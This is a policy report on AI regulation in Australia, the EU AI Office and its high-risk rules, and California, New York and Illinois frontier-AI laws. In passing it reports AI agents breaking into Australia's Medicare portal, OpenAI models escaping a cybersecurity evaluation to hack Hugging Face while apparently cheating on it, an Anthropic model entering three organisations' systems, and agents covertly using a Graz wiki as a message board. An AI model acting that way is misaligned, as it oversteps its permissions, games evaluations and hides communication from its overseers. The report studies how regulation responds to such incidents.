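The breach does not explain the whole change of policy. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an end to the government's case-by-case approach to AI and plans for an AI office in his own department on 15 July, two months before he could have known about the breach, as FBC News reported in *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026). He also promised Australian Standards for AI, but the early emphasis was on protecting creative workers and setting rules for data centres, according to Gupta's *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (2026). The opposition called the office more bureaucracy, while the Greens senator David Shoebridge wanted an independent regulator, as The Nightly reported in *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*.

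Shoebridge got something close to that on 10 November, when Albanese promised legislation for a regulator of frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" for breaches.

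The institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It would remain a tester, but a company that refused to let anyone check its models would now have to answer to a regulator. Reformers in Britain have proposed the same separation of tester and regulator. Extending the controls to development is just as important, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was not a product on sale, and a duty that applied only at release would not have covered it.

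The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, but some commit it only to "consider" a change, such as mandatory, time-bound reporting. The review also asked it to consider changes to criminal law, including penalties for egregious breaches of the rules and a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. The proposed offence responds to a difficulty with hacking offences, which usually depend on what a person knew and intended. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

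The review came to agree with the critics that the market rewards companies for developing more capable systems quickly, and that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. But it also recommended secondments and staff exchanges with the frontier developers, and said the government should encourage these companies to set up research in Australia so that it would have more leverage over them. Secondments would add to the risk of capture, and a laboratory that employs Australians also gives the company some leverage over the government.

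The legislation is due in 2027, and the size of the fines and the meaning of "rapidly" are still undecided. If it passes, it will test British business secretary Jonathan Reynolds's claim that no country could pass such a law on its own. Australia is a smaller market than Britain, so developers would find it cheaper to leave. If they stay and comply, the British objection will look much weaker, at least for duties to allow testing and report incidents.

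The plan will also need people who can do the testing. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set capability requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where those people were in the plan.

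## The EU AI Office: power to demand information, test, restrict and fine

The European Union already has most of the powers that Australia plans to create in 2027. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models whether or not the developers agree, take models off the EU market and fine companies that break the rules. It spent the first four months after that date asking questions, and public reports up to early December mention no fine and no restriction on any model.

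Under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the AI Office is a "function" of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and any mention of the Office in the AI Act legally means the Commission. The same organisation therefore tests models and regulates the companies that make them. An OpenAI engineer who tells the Office about a model's odd behaviour is telling the body that can fine OpenAI, which is the arrangement the Tony Blair Institute wanted Britain to avoid. The Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU, so it has interests besides safety when it deals with American companies.

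### What the Act requires of developers

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the rules cover models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

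The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets out four main duties for all providers of these models. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and give this record to the AI Office on request. They must explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

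The provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- tell the Commission that it is developing such a model;
- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks to find its flaws;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that come from developing the model;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

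Much of this list repeats what the leading developers had already promised the White House or agreed to in Seoul. The EU made those promises legally binding on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, do not apply yet.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or how much risk is too much. Harmonised European standards should eventually settle such questions, and a company that follows one will be legally presumed to comply. Until those standards exist, companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

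Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can cite it as evidence of compliance, while other companies have to satisfy the Commission another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Meta the most prominent company that did not sign. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will trust signatories more, and that other companies should expect more requests for information and more detailed ones. It must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

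This gives the Code more force than the voluntary promises in Britain and the United States. A company can drop a voluntary promise by rewriting its own policy, as Anthropic did with its pledge on training, but a developer that abandons the Code still has all its legal duties and must show the Commission how else it is meeting them. The developer may persuade the Commission to accept weaker measures, especially while there are no standards to compare them with.

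### From a question to a recall

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where these talks are not enough. The AI Office has held such talks since 2025. As with the British institute's private exchanges with developers, outsiders have trouble finding out what the talks achieve.

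**Request for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can also ask the Commission to make such a request. Refusing to answer is itself an offence, and the powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

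**Evaluation.** If a company's answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also investigate systemic risks without showing that the answers were insufficient, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The company must provide the access the Office requests, including to source code.

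*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these tests work. Testers may get the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what they do. Otherwise, the developer could use what it learned about the tests to train its next model to pass them.

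The regulation also addresses capture by developers. When the Commission chooses an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or money with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice. These rules are sensible, but they will shrink an already small pool of qualified testers.

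**Corrective measures.** Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with its basic duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also tell the provider to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one can expect a fine. A provider may instead offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This could be the most useful of these powers, because it turns a developer's private assurance into an obligation that the developer can no longer revise by itself.

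None of these articles requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, but the implementing regulation adds an emergency power. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it provisionally finds that the provider has broken the Act. This is close to the power to halt a release that the British Commons committee found missing in Britain. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention emergency measures, so a company might argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did not grant.

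**Fines.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. He also says the maximum is 1% for companies that refuse information or access, but the official text sets it at 3% for those offences too.

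The Commission can fine a provider only if it shows that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

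### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Firms that build on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission if they think the model's developer has broken the rules.

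On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers, describes the requests as less simple than that title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties.

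It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among those 30. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the August requests went mainly to companies not already in informal talks with the Office, and in September the Commission would not say whether the two had received one. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests had two strands, one on safety and one on copyright and transparency, so the two accounts may describe different groups of recipients.

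dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. The demands concerned two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and a model from Anthropic got into the systems of three organisations without permission. The companies had volunteered some documents, but these did not satisfy the AI Office, which then sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster Euronews. The British institute has no power to demand information and could only have asked the companies to volunteer more.

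Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked more questions in November. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has repeatedly used its power to demand information, but there is no public sign that it has used its powers to test, restrict or fine. In November, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and AI researchers, including Stuart Russell, published an open letter to EU leaders that asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Their request for evaluations suggests that they didn't know of any.

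Four months without a fine is little evidence that the AI Office is weak. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Within months of that law's first duties for the largest platforms taking effect, the Commission opened proceedings against X. It later opened others against TikTok, Meta and other companies, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He thinks the companies still took the law more seriously once the Commission sent them questions and preliminary findings. The AI Office has not yet published any preliminary findings.

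The Commission has been more forceful in its public threats. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in public in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", which was an overstatement because its rules on high-risk uses had just been postponed.

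### Thirty-six people and many declarations

The unit that oversees the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one for each company that received the first requests, although only some of those companies make models with systemic risk. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and no powers. A report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

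The AI Office's workload is also growing, as it now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. Outside experts can take on some of the testing, but Christoph thinks even fewer people are qualified to test frontier models independently than work in the unit. The regulators' lack of resources is one of the main worries in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview programme about the EU's rules.

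With so few people, the Office has to trust much of what companies tell it. The November open letter objects that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model determines whether the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, but outsiders can only estimate that amount. A company that understated the figure could escape the extra duties until someone noticed.

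The law does make lying riskier. A company that makes a false statement to the British institute might lose some goodwill, whereas the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of turnover for a misleading answer to a formal request. Lawyers will therefore check answers carefully, which should make the answers more accurate but may also make them less informative. The Commission still needs a way to discover that an answer is false. An employee may report it through the whistleblower channel, or testers may find that the model behaves differently from how its documentation describes. Such tests take staff and time, so the Office can probably run only a few a year at its present size.

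### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of reporting

In July, two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, hacked into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. They were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. According to Stan, they were trying to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI described the events publicly.

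Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post" and called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). If he was right, the reporting duty had failed in its most important case so far, even though it had been law for almost a year.

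However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) states that OpenAI also disclosed the intrusion to the AI Office. The date of that disclosure would show whether the reporting duty worked, but it does not seem to be public. OpenAI may have notified the Office only after publishing its post, in which case the duty did little. Or it may have reported confidentially beforehand, leaving members of the Parliament to find out from the blog, in which case the duty worked but nobody outside the Commission could tell.

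The same problem arose in September. OpenAI confirmed on the 5th that its agents had been using a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about this for weeks before the public confirmation. Regnier would not say when the Commission received the incident report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay, which the Act does not define in days. The Commission could clear up much of this by publishing the date it receives each report, which would reveal no secrets about the model.

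Some incidents will stay unknown outside the company, and the Scientific Panel's experts warned Virkkunen in October that many may go unreported. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier with a standard template, and it assures companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance is a sensible response to the fear that regulation makes companies less candid. But OpenAI and Anthropic know that a report can still prompt a formal investigation.

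### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The intrusion also exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product in service.

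An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission's position makes sense as policy, because an attack does the victim just as much harm if the model is not yet on sale. Its reading of the law looks strongest when the company already sells the model, because the provider must then reduce systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use. It would be strange if further testing suspended that duty. A model that no customer has ever used is a much harder case, because the definition seems to exclude it. Herbosch argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but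 that future incidents may fall outside the Act. The courts may have to decide, unless the EU amends the definition first.

Even a successful case against OpenAI would not compensate Hugging Face. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Benifei told Jahangir's programme about the gaps this leaves for people seeking redress when an AI system harms them.

### Cost, delay and pressure from Washington

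Critics of binding rules worry that they are expensive, and the AI Act does require a lot of paperwork. This matters less for the largest developers, which were already testing their models and writing safety frameworks before the law required it. Their added expense is mainly documenting that work and answering the Office. A smaller firm that trains a model just above the lower threshold has fewer people to do this. The Commission addresses the problem by sparing such a firm the systemic-risk duties, exempting open-source developers from part of the documentation, and offering the Code and informal talks as help with the rest. The open letter goes further and argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies, but so far this is only a prediction.

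A related fear is that Europeans will get new models late or not at all. The Act requires no approval before release, so a developer that finishes its own tests and paperwork in time can launch in the EU on the same day as anywhere else. The official's promise not to enforce during testing should also reassure developers. But the emergency power could stop a launch, and a cautious company may hold back a model while it works out what the Commission wants. Cornelißen advises project managers to plan for a model becoming unavailable in the EU, though he considers it unlikely. To show how quickly this can happen, he cites Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which the US government caused.

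Evidence on delays is thin, partly because the Commission has declined to say which versions of the companies' models are available in the EU. But the AI Act has not ended all European access. On 10 September, more than a month after the enforcement powers began, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both companies allowed this while another EU body was preparing to investigate them. This is some evidence against the British business secretary's warning that a country which legislates could lose access to frontier models. It doesn't refute the warning, since the EU is a much larger market than Britain and ENISA does not enforce the AI Act.

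American pressure may be harder to resist. The best-known developers are American, so a large fine would probably fall on an American company. The US testing centre's job includes representing such companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The Commission would decide on the fine while also being responsible for Europe's trade with the United States. An independent regulator would be freer to ignore possible retaliation, although its government would still suffer the consequences.

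Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. The Commission is also seeking an agreement that would make the confrontation unnecessary. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has so far failed to persuade Trump to back a global pact on AI, and has renewed its efforts since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees an opportunity to discuss global rules with the new Congress but expects this to take time. Meanwhile, the Commission will have to decide how to respond to the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it finds them inadequate again, its next legal step is to demand access to the models.

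## EU rules for high-risk uses: law that waits for standards

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect that postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. The technical standards describing how companies could meet the rules were not ready, and most member states had not finished appointing the authorities that would check compliance.

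To see how the rules work, suppose a small German company sells software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and ranks them by score for a recruiter.

### What the Act asks of hiring software

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including hiring. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. A provider may decide that a product with a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a standard format. It must then write down its reasons before it sells the product and show them to the authorities on request. The German company can't use this exemption, because software that profiles people is always high-risk.

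Before it sells the software, the company must:

- look for ways the software could harm applicants, such as marking down people who took time off to raise children, and reduce those risks;
- train and test it on data that represent the people it will score, and check the data for bias;
- document how it works and build in logs of what it does;
- give employers instructions that explain its limits;
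- design it so that a recruiter can understand a score and overrule it;
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose;
- run a quality management system, which includes watching how the product performs after sale.

To check whether its software marks down applicants of a particular ethnicity, the company needs to know the ethnicity of some applicants, but data protection law restricts the use of such information. The AI Act makes an exception for this purpose, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

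The German company then assesses for itself whether its hiring software conforms to the Act. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor. The company signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters it in an EU database. No official has to see the software before employers start using it. In that respect the rules resemble the voluntary promises of frontier developers. The difference is that an authority can later inspect the product and punish a false declaration, so self-assessment works only if such an authority exists.

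The employer has duties too, such as following the instructions and putting a competent person in charge of oversight. A public employer, such as a city council, must also assess the software's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

### Who could take it off the market

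National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that they can demand a provider's documentation, datasets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties. They can also order a product off the market. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a rejected applicant, can complain to them. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure is the maximum for a small company.

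The AI Office takes over supervision when the seller also made the underlying model or when the tool is part of a very large online platform. The German company would stay under national supervision even if it built its product on an OpenAI model. If a national authority suspects that a company supervised by the Office has broken the rules, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must reply within four months.

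### How a private standard acquires legal force

The Act does not state how accurate a hiring program must be, or how closely its training data must match the applicants. The EU leaves such details to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls the resulting standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject, the standards gain legal force in stages.

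1. The Commission asks for a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover. For the AI Act it requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, human oversight and accuracy.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, writes the draft. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
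3. After consultation and approval by the national bodies, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
4. The Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.
5. From then on, the law presumes that a product which meets the standard also meets the requirements that the standard covers.

This is the presumption of conformity, and it shifts the burden of proof to the authority. If the German company follows a cited standard on bias and the authority still thinks the software is unfair, the authority must show that it breaks the Act. A company that ignores the standard commits no offence, but it must show for itself that it complies, which few small companies would choose to do. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models does not shift the burden in this way.

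A voluntary standard from NIST has no such legal force by itself. An American maker of hiring software can follow or ignore NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide published in 2023. Following it may reassure customers, but no federal authority then has to presume that the software is lawful. This also makes NIST's work easier, because it can publish a guide, see how companies use it and revise it without changing anyone's legal position.

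AI safety institutes could write standards themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes such a proposal by Kristina Fort, who helped survey the first institutes. Fort expects the institutes' expertise to let them work faster than the international standards bodies, though others may see the institutes as less legitimate. The gain in speed is probably worth it for a method of measuring hacking ability, but legitimacy matters more for hiring software, because a standard on bias partly settles how fairly employers must treat people.

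### Why the standards were late

The Commission asked for the standards in 2023, and CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish them by August 2025. That April, Euronews (2025) reported that the standards would not be ready until 2026. The delay affected the whole programme.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delay on the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, a timetable that was tight from the start, and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. He adds that some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international standards. That last problem may be the hardest to solve with more staff. Engineers can use measurements to agree on how much current a cable should carry, but not on how large a difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable. The committee also couldn't just copy ISO/IEC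 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, because the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new one.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, and also cut the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

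### Who sits on the drafting committee

Critics object that many of the experts who write these standards work for the companies that will have to follow them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Another organisation questioned the Commission about the committee's mix of experts and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC, and later raised similar concerns in a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

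Smith's description of the committee as unusually diverse doesn't refute this, since a diverse committee can still have a majority from business. There are innocent reasons for such a majority. Companies know how their systems work, and they can pay someone to attend meetings for years, which a charity or a university department usually can't. The Commission funds a programme to help with this, but it has spread a little over €7 million across more than 900 experts on all kinds of digital standards, an average of less than €8,000 each.

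Who sits on the committee matters to the public because of the presumption of conformity. If the committee adopted an easy test for bias and the Commission cited it, the German company could run the test and pass, and the authority would then have to prove that the software was still unlawful. A large company may instead prefer a strict standard that smaller rivals will struggle to meet, but applicants would not necessarily gain from that either.

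The main safeguard is the Commission's review, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law. But it is already late, which gives it a reason to accept the standards it receives. The fast track increases this risk, since a small group drawn from people already active will probably have the same balance as the existing committee, and fewer stages give outsiders fewer chances to object.

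More public experts on the committee would help. Fort recommends that AI safety institutes lend their technical knowledge to the bodies that represent their countries in international standards work, and the institutes of EU countries could do the same at JTC 21. Their staff have no product to sell, but most of them specialise in frontier models, and standards for hiring software require people who understand discrimination and employment.

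### Half-built enforcement

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors that some products need. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU* found most of them behind schedule. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for 8 of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Three of those entries were marked as awaiting a national decision.

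The list was out of date, so it made the situation look somewhat worse than it was. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine countries had appointed both kinds of authority. Another twelve, including France and Germany, had appointed one or had plans under way, and six had appointed neither. The German cabinet had approved a bill in February that would give both jobs to the Federal Network Agency, but parliament still had to pass it.

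A later survey, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), identified 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries, which seems more encouraging. But a few of these may only be planned, since the survey counts Austria and Belgium among the countries with one main authority, and neither had formally appointed one in June. The total also doesn't show how many people at these authorities could examine a hiring program, which matters more than the number of authorities.

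All 27 countries had named the existing bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. These bodies could be the first to hear that a hiring program is rejecting older applicants. Under the amended Act, though, they get a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority. Where no such authority exists, an equality commission has to rely on the powers other laws give it.

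Market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 despite the postponement, so enforcement can begin in any country that has set one up, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). These authorities can enforce the Act's bans, including the ban on software that reads workers' emotions, but not yet the duties for high-risk systems.

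### The postponement

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the late standards and the missing authorities as its reasons for the delay. The duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as the hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

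The Commission first proposed a movable start date. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and those for products after twelve months. In that proposal, the dates now in the law were only the latest possible start dates. Parliament and the member states made them the actual dates, which was an improvement because companies can now plan and nobody on the drafting committee can delay the start by working slowly.

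The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If the German company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers for years. This gives it a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even if a change would make the scores fairer. The exemption may not last long, because companies update software often, but that depends on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

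### Was the delay justified?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, urged the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The amending law accepts much of their reasoning, stating that starting without standards would have raised costs sharply and led countries to apply the rules differently. The case for delay is strongest for small companies, because large competitors can more easily afford to do compliance work twice. Without a standard, the German company would have had to pay lawyers and consultants to guess what "accurate enough" means, then perhaps redo the work when the standard appeared.

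Digital rights campaigners and trade unions opposed the package of changes that included the delay. More than 120 organisations warned in November 2025 that it would roll back protections people had only just won. Employers already use software to rank job applicants, who now have to wait another 16 months for protections that the EU adopted in 2024. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but a rejected applicant who can't see how the software works will struggle to prove a breach of either.

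The opponents can also fairly complain that the delay rewarded lateness. The member states that failed to appoint authorities then voted in the Council to postpone the rules those authorities would have enforced. The Commission could have taken them to court. It could also have made up for the missing standards by writing "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity under the Act. In April 2025 its spokesman said it might consider temporary solutions if needed. By July 2026 the specifications and other guidance were late as well.

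The Act did not make the duties legally dependent on the standards, so the EU could have started the simpler duties on time. A company hardly needs a European standard to keep logs or to tell employers what its software can't do. There was a better case for delaying the duties on accuracy, bias and human oversight. Starting the duties in stages would have been untidy, and nobody would have enforced them at first in countries without an authority, but companies would have had to begin keeping the records that inspectors will later want.

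This case complicates the argument that binding rules are the main thing AI safety institutes lack, as NIST does with its voluntary guides. The EU had binding duties, but companies could not confidently interpret them and many countries could not enforce them. If a legislature adopts obligations before the means to interpret and enforce them exist, those gaps may become the best argument for postponing the obligations, as they did in the EU.

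The EU's rules for general-purpose models started on time, even though they also lacked harmonised standards. The Code of Practice served in place of the standards, and the Commission was the only enforcer, so no national parliament had to pass a law first. It also helped that the rules applied to only a few dozen companies. High-risk systems have far more providers and uses ranging from exam scoring to surgery, so a single code and a single office would probably not have been enough for them.

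The new timetable is tight too. Even if CEN and CENELEC meet their target of late 2026, the Commission must still review the standards before it can cite them. To give the makers of hiring software the six months it originally proposed, the Commission would have to finish by 2 June 2027. Its guidance on monitoring products after sale isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them unless the EU passes another law to postpone the rules.

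## California, New York and Illinois: reporting duties backed by fines

Three American states have placed binding duties on frontier developers without setting up an AI safety institute. California enacted the first law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws on the same template. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the state about certain dangerous incidents. They don't give the state a right to test a model. Only California's law is in force so far, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

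### One template, three versions

SB 53 is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53.

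Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final version left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Illinois included both in the law it enacted in July 2026, becoming the first state to require yearly audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

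The entries below come mainly from the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and, for Illinois, the Illinois Senate Republicans' summary, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
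| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Must publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit findings |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
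| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on these risks | None in the Act | Yes, with extra duties on internal reporting |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
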